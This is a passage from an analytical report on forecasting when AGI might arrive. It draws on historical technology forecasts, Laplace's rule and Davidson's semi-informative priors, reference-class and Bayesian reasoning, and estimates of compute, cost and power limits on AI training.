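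The estimate of a decade proved too optimistic. Engineers turned the iodine laser into a megawatt-class weapon, which the Pentagon mounted in a Boeing 747 and used to destroy a ballistic missile in a test in February 2010. The laser's power had grown roughly 200-fold in 23 years. But Defense Secretary Robert Gates had told Congress in 2009 that it would have to be 20 to 30 times more powerful to work from a useful distance, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2011. In 2026 no country relies on lasers or particle beams to stop long-range missiles, and the American defence against them uses interceptors. Lasers are now being built for easier targets. In December 2025 Israel received its first Iron Beam, a laser of about 100 kilowatts that shoots down rockets and drones.

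### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who was presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control it within two decades. In 1980 the US Congress set a goal of a demonstration plant by the end of the century. In 2014 the defence company Lockheed Martin said it could have a prototype reactor in five years and one small enough for a truck in about ten. All of these dates have passed, and as of 2026 no fusion plant sells electricity.

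Fusion is an example of how a long, steady trend can stall. Physicists track progress with the triple product, which multiplies the density of the hot fuel by its temperature and by how long it holds its heat. From the late 1960s to the late 1990s they raised the triple product about 10,000-fold, doubling it roughly every two years. Progress then almost stopped for more than two decades, less than a factor of ten short of reactor conditions. The next step required a much larger machine, the international reactor ITER in France. Governments did not begin work on it until 2007, and it is now due to start running on full fusion fuel in 2039. Growth in AI training compute also depends mostly on spending and could stall in the same way.

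Another approach, which compresses a fuel pellet with lasers, has done better recently. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which the US government built mainly to study nuclear weapons, produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. By 2025 its output had reached 8.6 megajoules. But its lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid per shot, so it still uses about 35 times as much energy as it releases.

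### Quantum technology

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and for certain problems it could be vastly faster than an ordinary computer. Security agencies became interested after the mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. By 2020 the promises made for quantum computing had spread well beyond code-breaking. Grobman (2020), then chief technology officer of the security company McAfee, wrote *Quantum Computing's Cyber-Threat to National Security* for a US defence journal. The article held out the prospect of "tremendous advancements" in biology, chemistry and physics, and of faster vaccine development.

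In *Quantum Technology Hype and National Security*, which follows his 2020 article of the same name, Smith (2022) treats hype as talk that raises expectations and so changes what people fund and fear, whether or not it proves accurate. He prefers this to treating hype as exaggeration, which an analyst would test by comparing the claim with the evidence. He compares hype with threat inflation, in which officials overstate a danger, and with securitization, in which they gain support for exceptional measures by presenting an issue as a matter of security. He argues that hype is common in national security, that audiences accept it to varying degrees and that its content is familiar from one technology to the next. Because his approach does not depend on whether a claim is accurate, an analyst can use it to study hype before anyone knows how the technology will turn out, but cannot use it to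 show whether a forecast is too optimistic. Smith offers quantum technology as a proof of concept, but a single case cannot establish how common hype is.

*Pentagon Trying to Manage Quantum Science Hype* (Inside Quantum Technology, 2020) reported that Paul Lopata, the Pentagon's director for quantum science, was trying to lower expectations of how soon the military could use quantum technology. Some of the best-known warnings were also quite careful. In 2015 the Canadian cryptographer Michele Mosca gave a one-in-seven chance that a quantum computer would break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard, by 2026, and even odds by 2031. Nobody has publicly broken it with a quantum computer. Since Mosca thought a break by 2026 was unlikely, this is little evidence of his forecasting skill, and his 2031 forecast cannot yet be judged.

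Quantum computing has since advanced in both methods and hardware. In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 20 million qubits. By 2025 Craig Gidney of Google had cut the estimate to just under a million by improving the method. Google's Willow chip showed in 2024 that errors can fall as engineers combine more qubits into one protected unit, but it had only 105 qubits. Governments are already replacing vulnerable encryption because an adversary can store encrypted messages today and read them once a capable quantum computer exists. Atomic clocks, which rely on quantum physics, have helped guide weapons through GPS for decades, but people rarely count them when they ask whether quantum technology has met expectations.

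### The atomic bomb

The standard example of a forecast that technology outran is Ernest Rutherford's. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of getting power from atoms were "the merest moonshine", in the wording of *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933). *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives a more qualified version, in which he was speaking of what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

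With that condition, Rutherford was right. His colleagues had recently split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and each split released about 17 million electron volts. But only about one proton in 100 million hit its target. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experimenters used about six million times more energy than they got out. Niels Bohr was also doubtful, saying in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". A forecaster working from precedent would have agreed, because predictions of atomic power had gone unfulfilled since 1903, when the chemist Frederick Soddy described the Earth as a storehouse of explosives. A forecaster working from trends would have agreed too, because no trend pointed towards a net gain in energy.

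The physicist Leo Szilard was annoyed when he read about Rutherford's speech. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he realized on 12 September 1933, the day after the speech, that a reaction would sustain itself if an atom released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. He patented the idea in 1934 without knowing which element would work, and his early candidates, beryllium and indium, failed. In the last days of 1938 he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A month later he learned that German chemists had split uranium, and he cabled the Admiralty to ignore his request.

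In 1936 Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce them with little energy. Uranium fission provided neutrons, about 2.5 per split on average. Badash and colleagues conclude that even after the discovery of fission, most physicists expected the next generation to build any weapon. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in December 1942, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. Once the mechanism was known, official forecasts were too early. In 1941 a British government committee thought the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

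### The intercontinental missile

Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that a rocket with a range of 3,000 miles was "impossible today and will be impossible for many years". The best existing rocket, Germany's V-2, carried a ton of explosives about 200 miles. In his 1949 book *Modern Arms and Free Men*, Bush argued that long-range missiles would be astronomically expensive and too inaccurate, and that nobody would trust a scarce atomic bomb to such an unreliable carrier (Gainor, 2011, *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*).

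The argument depended on the bombs of 1949, which were few, heavy and, by later standards, weak. In the early 1950s American scientists found that they could build light thermonuclear warheads that were hundreds of times more powerful. The distance at which a bomb does a given amount of blast damage grows with the cube root of its power, so a warhead 500 times more powerful can land about eight times as far from its target and do the same blast damage. In 1954 an Air Force advisory committee recommended relaxing the accuracy requirement from about 1,500 feet to between two and three nautical miles, which is eight to twelve times as far. The Air Force gave the missile high priority that year.

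The Soviet Union flew its first intercontinental missile, the R-7, in August 1957, less than twelve years after Bush's testimony. The American Atlas became operational in September 1959. A range of 3,000 miles had been impossible "for many years", as Bush said, but his later claim that such weapons would never survive a cost analysis was wrong. Air Force planners made a better forecast. In the late 1940s they expected long-range missiles to take at least ten years, according to a book from the National Academies.

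Bush also had the power to make his forecast come true. He chaired the boards that oversaw military research from 1946 to 1948, and Gainor judges that, with money already tight, Bush probably had only to state his doubts to discourage missile work. Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Edmund Beard argued in 1976 that the United States could have built the missile considerably earlier if the Air Force had not preferred bombers. Gainor replies that the main reasons for waiting were weak warheads and unsolved engineering problems, and that the Air Force was already busy adopting jets and nuclear weapons. Gainor has the better evidence on the warheads, since the decision to build the missile came so soon after the thermonuclear breakthrough. But a forecast of failure can delay a technology, much as the hype that Smith describes can attract money to one.

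### What separated the two groups

The table compares what engineers had achieved at a given date with what the technology needed.

| Technology and date | Best achieved | Needed | Shortfall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile, 1945 | 200 miles | 5,000 miles | 25× | Flew in 1957 |
| Laser fusion, 2025 | 8.6 megajoules a shot | More than 300 megajoules | 35× | No power plant |
| Chemical laser, 1987 | 200 kilowatts | At least 20 megawatts | 100× | No defence against long-range missiles |
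| Quantum code-breaking, 2025 | 105 qubits | Just under a million | About 10,000× | Not publicly achieved |
| Atomic energy, 1933 | Six million times more energy in than out | More out than in | 6,000,000× | Reactor in 1942, bomb in 1945 |

The shortfalls are measured in different units, so they are not strictly comparable. The missile had the smallest gap, and engineers closed it by improving a rocket that already worked. Atomic energy had by far the largest, and physicists never closed it but made it irrelevant by replacing proton bombardment with fission. The size of a shortfall is therefore a good guide while the method stays the same, but it can't be used to predict a discovery like fission.

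Whether a physical mechanism was known does not distinguish the technologies that fell short of forecasts from those that outran them. Lasers, fusion and Shor's algorithm all had a known mechanism when people made the optimistic forecasts, while atomic energy lacked one in 1933. Funding does not distinguish them either. SDI cost about $30 billion in its first decade, though not all of it went to directed energy, while the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost about $2 billion, or nearly $24 billion in 2011 dollars. Money did speed up both successes once the main uncertainty was resolved. Steady measured progress helped in quantum computing and, for a long time, in fusion, but such progress can stop short of the goal, as it did in fusion.

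The existence of a working prototype best separates the technologies that outran forecasts from those that fell short. The V-2 had already hit cities, and Fermi's reactor had shown that a chain reaction would run before the United States finished its bomb factories. Laboratory lasers were prototypes of only one component of a missile defence. The full system needed many components to meet their performance targets at once, against an opponent who could respond with decoys, whereas a rocket engineer in 1950 had only physical problems such as gravity and heat to overcome. With only five cases, though, it is easy to find a feature in hindsight that sorts them neatly. Paul Scharre, in his preface to CNAS's *Directed-Energy Weapons* (2015), calls picking promising military technologies "more art than science".

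AI resembles the missile more than the laser on most of these points. Millions of people use its products, its progress has been measured, and it has a great deal of funding. But nobody can fill in its row of the table, because there is no agreed requirement for AGI. Measured by time horizon, the shortfall in early 2026 ranged from 14-fold to about 17,000-fold, depending on the threshold.

### Do technologies follow the hype cycle?

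Analysts who have seen several of these disappointments often expect a standard pattern. The consulting firm Gartner describes a hype cycle with five phases. A breakthrough attracts attention, expectations rise to a peak, and disappointment follows as early users report poor results. Some users then learn how to apply the technology, and finally it becomes mainstream. Gartner places dozens of technologies on this cycle.

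The evidence that new technologies follow a cycle of excitement, disappointment and then wide use is weak. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended the investor Michael Mullany's 2016 analysis of Gartner's data, which followed technologies over time. Perhaps a fifth went through the whole cycle. Many spread without a slump, and about six in ten of those that slumped never recovered. Together, these figures imply that about half of all the technologies slumped. An analyst who sees a new technology at its peak should therefore put the chance of a slump near even, and should not count on a recovery. Gartner places technologies on the cycle using its own judgement, and Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania calls the data "vibe-based".

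Academic studies also cast doubt on the hype cycle. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for the cycle in Gartner's own reports and found inconsistencies in them. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) examines internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and concludes that hype patterns "vary a lot". The cycle also has no timescale, so planners cannot use it to predict dates. It fits the cases here badly. Missiles went from official doubt to deployment without a public slump, and fusion has had several rounds of excitement and disappointment without reaching the market.

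### How the lists get made

People compile lists of hyped technologies after the fact and tend to leave out the ones that succeeded. In 1946, Bush discouraged the Navy and the Air Force from pursuing satellites, which then sounded at least as far-fetched as fusion power did in 1955. American satellites have photographed other countries' missile bases since 1960, and nobody cites them as an example of hype.

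Forgetting successes can greatly inflate an estimated failure rate. Suppose defence planners were excited about 100 technologies, of which 60 worked and 40 failed. Decades later, a critic remembers all 40 failures as hype but only ten of the successes, because the other 50 have become ordinary equipment. The critic would calculate a failure rate of 80 percent, when the true rate was 40 percent. To find the true rate, a researcher would have to start from lists made before anyone knew the outcomes.

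Lists of false alarms have the same defect. In September 2026 the political analyst Ian Bremmer argued in GZERO Media that the record of technology panics "is not encouraging" for people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, citing alarm about printing, radio and television. Including Soddy's fear of atomic explosives would change that record considerably. Bremmer also argues that the accounts of how AI would kill everyone are vague.

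Optimists also choose their examples selectively. They quote Rutherford and Bush because those two made memorable mistakes, and forget the sceptics who were right. For example, the United States spent about $1 billion from 1946 to 1961 trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber, but the engineers who said the shielding would be too heavy left no famous quotation.

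## Turning precedents into a probability

An analyst who thinks AI's earlier booms are a guide to this one still has to convert them into a probability. Two analysts can agree on every historical fact and give probabilities of AGI by 2036 that differ by a factor of eight, because they count past attempts differently or start with different expectations.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the simplest method while asking how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n trials with s successes, his rule of succession gives the chance that the next trial succeeds as

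(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The result is the same as if the observer had seen one extra success and one extra failure at the start. AGI has never arrived, so s is zero and the chance is 1 / (n + 2).

Counting three AI booms that did not produce AGI (machine translation in the 1950s, general problem-solving programs in the 1960s and expert systems in the 1980s) gives a 1/5, or 20 percent, chance that the next one will. Treating the first two as a single boom raises the chance to 1/4, or 25 percent.

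Counting by year gives a lower figure. Historians usually date the field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which makes 70 years without AGI by the end of 2026. The chance for 2027 is 1/72, or 1.4 percent. For the next ten years, the analyst multiplies each year's chance of failure, 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which comes to 71/81. That leaves 10/81, or 12 percent, for AGI by the end of 2036. Counting by month, with 840 failures, gives nearly the same result, 12.5 percent. Counting by boom changes the result more, because there are only two or three failures and a boom has no fixed length.

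Laplace's rule works badly when there is little record to go on. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that it would have given AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance within ten years. The ten-year figure would have been 83 percent with two-year trials and 99 percent with monthly trials. Laplace's assumptions leave out the common knowledge that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Starting from such high odds also inflates later forecasts. At the end of 2020 the rule gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036, which Davidson thought much too high.

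### Davidson's model

Davidson, like Cotra, wrote his report for Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since received only yearly figures on the inputs to AI research and the news that AGI had not arrived. He asked what this person, who would know nothing about what AI systems can do, should believe about AGI.

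Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the model with diagrams, as a series of yearly trials that all have the same unknown chance of success. Davidson kept that much of Laplace's method but replaced the 50 percent starting point with a first-trial probability, 1/N, which the forecaster chooses. After n failures, the chance on the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v)

Here v, the number of "virtual successes", determines how fast failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Suppose N is 100 and 50 years of research have failed. If v is 1, the yearly chance of success drops from 1/100 to 1/150. If v is 0.1, it drops to 1/600, which Davidson considers an overreaction. If v is 10, it drops only to 1/105. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and finds that the choice within that range matters little. When v is 1, the chance of success in the next m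 trials is m / (N + n + m − 1).

The first-trial probability matters far more, and Davidson used four reference classes to choose it.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; conservatively 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
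| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class he listed 11 successful efforts, which took a median of 75 years. To account for having listed only successes and for AGI being unusually hard, he put the chance of success within 100 years of effort at 25 percent, which makes N about 300. The conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

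The third class is a check on the method. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's EA Forum post, noted that the same reasoning should apply to other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading. If the method made many of them likely within a decade, something would be wrong with it. Davidson assumed that scientists were working on ten transformative technologies and expected fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in ten years, so he capped the first-year chance at about 1/100.

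Davidson settled on a first-year chance of 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. The chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is then 16 / (300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 4 percent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the approach useless, because AI research had no clear first trial and nobody could sensibly give one a probability. This would be a serious problem if Davidson had guessed the first year's chance directly, but he derived it from longer periods. A first-year chance of 1/300 means even odds of success within 299 years. His figures also hardly change if the trials are months instead of years.

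In the model, 64 years of failure lower a first-year chance of 1/300 only to a yearly chance of 1/364. A forecaster who always expected AGI to take a long time therefore learns little from the common sceptical argument that researchers have promised it since the 1950s and always failed. Davidson concludes that failure so far cannot by itself justify putting the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5 percent. Anyone who goes lower must have thought, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

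The failure to build AGI by 2020 counts heavily against optimistic forecasts. A first-year chance of 1/10 implies an 88 percent chance of AGI by 2020. A forecaster who in 1956 gave equal weight to first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 should have given the 1/10 estimate only 7 percent of the weight by 2020.

### Counting researchers and compute

A calendar year is a crude unit of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He estimated from published papers that this total grows about 11 percent a year, compared with 4.3 percent for American research in general. Trials accumulate faster in AI than in a typical field, which roughly doubles the estimated probability for 2036.

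Davidson also defined trials in terms of compute, counting each 1 percent increase in the size of the largest training run as one trial. This required a way to convert between research and compute. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. Total research effort roughly doubled in that time, so Davidson treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute.

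| Trials counted in | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All three combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

These are the chances of AGI by the end of 2036, as of 2020. The central combined figure starts with a 30 percent weight on each way of counting and the remaining 10 percent on AGI being impossible. It implies a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2100, with a range from 5 to 35 percent. Davidson acknowledges setting the weights by intuition.

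### The model after five years of growth

Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 should fall from 8 percent to 4.6 percent. But developers have since increased compute much faster than he assumed. In his cautious scenario, the largest training run of 2036 would cost $100 million on chips 100 times cheaper to use than those of 2020, or about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok 4 had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by 2025, so developers had covered nearly all of the growth in that scenario about eleven years early.

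The table's last column repeats the calculation with Davidson's inputs for a forecaster at the end of 2026, assuming Grok 4 is the largest training run so far. Every figure is the probability of AGI by the end of 2036.

| Trials counted in | Seen from 2020 | Seen from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 4% | 2.6% |
| Researcher-years | 8% | 5% |
| Compute, starting in 1956 | 7–13% | 5–13% |
| Compute, starting at 10^21 FLOP | 13–22% | 10–21% |

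In the two compute rows of the last column, the lower figure assumes that training compute grows 5× a year until 2030 and then stops growing, while the higher one assumes that this growth continues until the end of 2036. The count that starts in 1956 begins with the compute a dollar bought that year. Davidson's inputs put the even-odds point about 27 orders of magnitude above that, and developers have covered about 21. Another seven orders of magnitude would give a probability of 7 / (27 + 21 + 7), or 13 percent. The other count starts from the compute a human brain uses in two weeks, because Davidson reasoned that developers would need to run an AGI at least that long to debug it. Its even-odds point is Cotra's evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP.

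The 1,700-fold growth in training compute between GPT-3 and Grok 4 barely changed the compute-based estimates. Under the model, AGI had only about a 7 percent chance of arriving during that growth if the count starts in 1956, so the fact that it didn't arrive is weak evidence. Continued growth would also add new trials about as fast as past growth did. Larger runs than Grok 4 may exist, but a tenfold error in the starting compute changes these figures by less than a percentage point.

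Even the highest figure is well below what people who follow AI closely now expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Davidson's central figure for 2100 was 20 percent. He deliberately left out evidence of what AI systems can do, which the panel had seen, and offered his figure as a starting point to revise. He has not shown that such starting points are accurate. He suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left that for future research.

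### The reference-class problem

Davidson's four reference classes gave first-year chances that differed by a factor of sixty, from 1/3000 to 1/50. Any event belongs to many classes, each with its own base rate, and the statistics don't show which to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

Forecasters usually compare AI with failed hype, with general-purpose technologies (such as electricity, which spread through the whole economy), or with earlier human-level milestones such as championship chess. Suppose a company says that AGI will arrive in 2030. In the data on Gartner's hype cycle, about 30 percent of technologies slumped and never recovered, so an analyst who compares AGI with hyped technologies would allow a sizeable chance that the promise comes to nothing. An analyst who compares it with electrification, which took two to four decades to raise productivity, might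 accept the date but expect the economic effects between 2050 and 2070. Computer chess took four times as long as Simon and Newell forecast, and applying that single case to the four years from 2026 to 2030 gives AGI in 2042. All three comparisons are sensible, but they produce forecasts of different events.

The first two classes also have a problem that more data would not fix, because people call something failed hype after it fails and a general-purpose technology after it spreads. An analyst who puts AGI in either class has therefore assumed the outcome they are trying to forecast. Davidson's class of "ambitious but feasible technology" avoids this problem because someone could have applied the description before the outcome was known, but all his examples are successes.

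Narrowing the reference class makes the cases more similar but leaves fewer of them. A class of earlier attempts to build AGI contains two or three booms, all of which failed, and any base rate estimated from so few cases depends almost entirely on the forecaster's initial assumptions.

### A workshop that used reference classes

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes what forecasters did when given such data. The researchers ran a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They asked whether a project led by the US government would build the first AI that makes leading AI research teams ten times as fast, assuming that someone in the United States would build such a system by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led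 only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

Participants made their own estimates, saw everyone else's, and then received data on 35 past American innovations, sorted into five overlapping classes.

| Reference class | Share that the government led |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects (from Davidson's list) | 63% |
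| Technologies with both civilian and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Past AI developments | 23% |

Advanced AI fits all five descriptions. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also supplied a tool that combined the classes by regression. With equal weights, it gave a probability of 59 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 21 to 88 percent. After discussion, the participants' average forecast was 34 percent, with an average interval from 11 to 61 percent. The forecasters averaged 28 percent and the policy experts 40 percent.

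Eight of the eleven participants said the data had led them to raise their forecasts, but forecasts changed little on average. Initial estimates closely predicted final ones, with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit), though R² would also be high if everyone had moved up by the same large amount. Participants discounted the precedents for reasons specific to AI. Four thought the government would prefer to let companies lead, and four thought such a system might arrive before officials could organise a project.

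Nobody knows yet whether the forecasters discounted the data too much. The workshop was about who will build advanced AI, so its result can't tell us when that will happen. But it suggests that when five plausible reference classes give probabilities ranging from 23 to 78 percent, experienced forecasters use them to adjust an opinion they already hold.

### Updating a base rate on trends

A base rate such as Laplace's 12 percent leaves out the growth in compute, test scores and task lengths. Forecasters can add it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives:

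new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if AGI is near, divided by the chance of seeing it if AGI is not near. Suppose "near" means by the end of 2036. Laplace's 12 percent is odds of 10 to 71. If the trends are five times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not, the odds become 50 to 71, or 41 percent. If they are only 1.5 times as likely, the odds become 15 to 71, or 17 percent.

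Much of the dispute between the trend camp and the precedent camp is about this ratio. Both can agree that trends like today's would probably be visible if AGI were near, say with 90 percent probability. They disagree about how likely such trends would be if AGI were far off. A forecaster who puts that probability at 18 percent gets a ratio of 5, and one who puts it at 60 percent gets 1.5.

Precedent therefore matters twice, since the best evidence about misleading trends is also historical. The long stall in fusion supports a ratio near 1.5. The old AI booms are poor examples of misleading trends because none had a comparable record of measurement, which is a good argument for a higher ratio. But nobody has counted how often comparable trends led to the expected result, so a forecaster can't tell from this argument whether to use three or thirty.

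The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. The table's first row uses Davidson's calendar-year figure, and the last assumes the present boom will last until 2036.

| Starting probability | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 5 | Ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (Davidson, calendar years) | 4% | 12% | 35% |
| 12% (Laplace, by year) | 17% | 41% | 74% |
| 20% (Laplace, by boom) | 27% | 56% | 83% |

To raise the probability of AGI by 2030 from Laplace's 12 percent to 50 percent, the evidence must be about 7 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Starting from Davidson's 2.6 percent, it must be about 37 times as likely. Someone confident of AGI by 2030 needs even stronger evidence, or a reason to reject both starting points.

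Treating related evidence as independent can inflate the result. If compute, test scores and task lengths each had a ratio of two and were independent, together they would multiply the odds by eight and raise 12 percent to 53 percent. But larger training runs drive much of the growth in test scores and task lengths. If the three were one piece of evidence, the right figure would be 22 percent. Using the same evidence twice can also inflate the result. Davidson's compute-based estimates already include the growth of training runs, so a forecaster who starts from his 21 percent should not update again because compute is growing fast.

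The calculation should also include unfavourable evidence. If the models' poor results on METR's tests of judgement are half as likely when AGI is near as when it is not, they halve the odds that it is near, and a forecaster at 41 percent should drop to 26 percent.

Forecasters rarely state their ratios, so it is hard to tell where they disagree. In the RAND report *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) conclude from trends and expert judgement that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. A reader could reasonably take "plausibly" to mean 17 percent or 41 percent.

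It would help if each camp stated its likelihood ratios before the evidence came in. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional trees, a method of generating forecasting questions about AI risk, and tried to measure how useful the answers would be. One suitable question, based on a test that Sarma and colleagues propose, is whether the largest new models improve on unfamiliar tasks. A sceptic who gives near-term AGI a 17 percent chance might say in advance that a clear improvement is four times likelier if AGI is near than if it is not. If the improvement then appeared, the sceptic would have to move to 46 percent.

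## Limits set by chips, electricity, money and data

AI can keep growing at its current pace only while developers can get the chips, electricity, money and data this requires. Some analysts therefore estimate how much of each developers would need a few years ahead and compare this with what suppliers could deliver. They estimate the need by extrapolating trends, and the supply mostly from precedent, such as how fast chip factories have expanded or how long power lines take to build. Their models therefore combine trend extrapolation with historical precedent, and the earlier ones are old enough to compare with what happened.

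### When training would cost too much

The steepest estimate of compute growth came from OpenAI researchers, who found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5× a year. In *AI and Compute*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated what continuing that trend would cost. They used the price of Google's cloud chips, about $450 for a petaFLOPS-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for a day. At that price, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $1.65 million to train in 2020, and a model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost more than $450 million. The cost would have passed the $13 billion spent to find the Higgs boson by May 2023, and US GDP by June 2026.

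Even if compute per dollar had doubled every two years, the last date would have moved only to May 2027. Counting chips gave a similar answer, since by December 2025 a single model would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If Lohn and Musser had undercounted the chips tenfold, that date would have moved by only a year, because the projected demand for compute rose so steeply.

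A CSET paper concluded that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs would stop growing 11.5× a year within two or three years, and might already have done so. That was correct. If the trend had continued, the largest run of mid-2025 would have used about 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 900 times more than xAI used for Grok 4. But the paper also expected developers to turn from scale towards better algorithms and narrower applications. Growth slowed to about 5× a year, and the largest run still became more than 1,500 times bigger between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Developers evidently thought the gains were worth the money, although CSET's follow-up work gave reasons to expect a slowdown. Its *Summary of Scaling AI* reported that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. The full paper pointed to diminishing returns, because raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million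 lifted the pass rate of AI-written programs only from about 65 to 75 percent.

Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report for the think tank CNAS, estimates when training would cost more than a private company could pay. He assumed that training compute doubles every 7 months and chip performance per dollar every 25.2 months, so the cost doubles every 9.7 months (1/7 − 1/25.2 ≈ 1/9.7). He started from an estimated $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022 and put the private limit in the tens of billions of dollars a year, the amount the largest technology companies were then investing. In another version, the doubling time for cost lengthens by 1.5 months each year, and chips improve more slowly from 2027 and stop improving by 2035.

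| | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, steady growth | $3.6 billion | $50 billion | $600 billion | $8 trillion |
| Cost, slowing growth | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion | $12 billion | $30 billion |
| Compute relative to GPT-4, steady growth | 380× | 13,000× | 500,000× | 17 million× |
| Compute relative to GPT-4, slowing growth and chip limits | 100× | 900× | 4,000× | 10,000× |

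Scharre calls the 1.5 months arbitrary and offers neither version as a prediction. The two versions give similar results at first but differ by a factor of more than a thousand by 2036, so the model is much more useful for the next few years than for the 2030s. Both have been fairly accurate so far. Grok 4 used about 24 times GPT-4's compute, and for 2025 the slowing version implies about 20 times and the steady version about 35.

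Scharre's spending limit was probably too low. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. That money also pays for experiments and for serving customers, so it doesn't show that anyone can afford a $40 billion training run. But Anthropic, a start-up, now spends more each year than Meta invested in 2022. Scharre did note that revenue from AI could raise what companies can afford.

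### Epoch AI's four limits

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), the most detailed of these studies, examines how large a training run each of four limits would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) | Supply behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 1 to 5 gigawatts |
| Power at several linked sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2 to 45 gigawatts |
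| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 20 to 400 million chips equal to Nvidia's H100 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |
| Latency (delays as chips exchange results) | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | Current network designs |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?", a 2024 Epoch AI report, concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use some 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, which is the level that growth of 4× a year would reach by then. The report projected that power would be the tightest limit, followed by chips.

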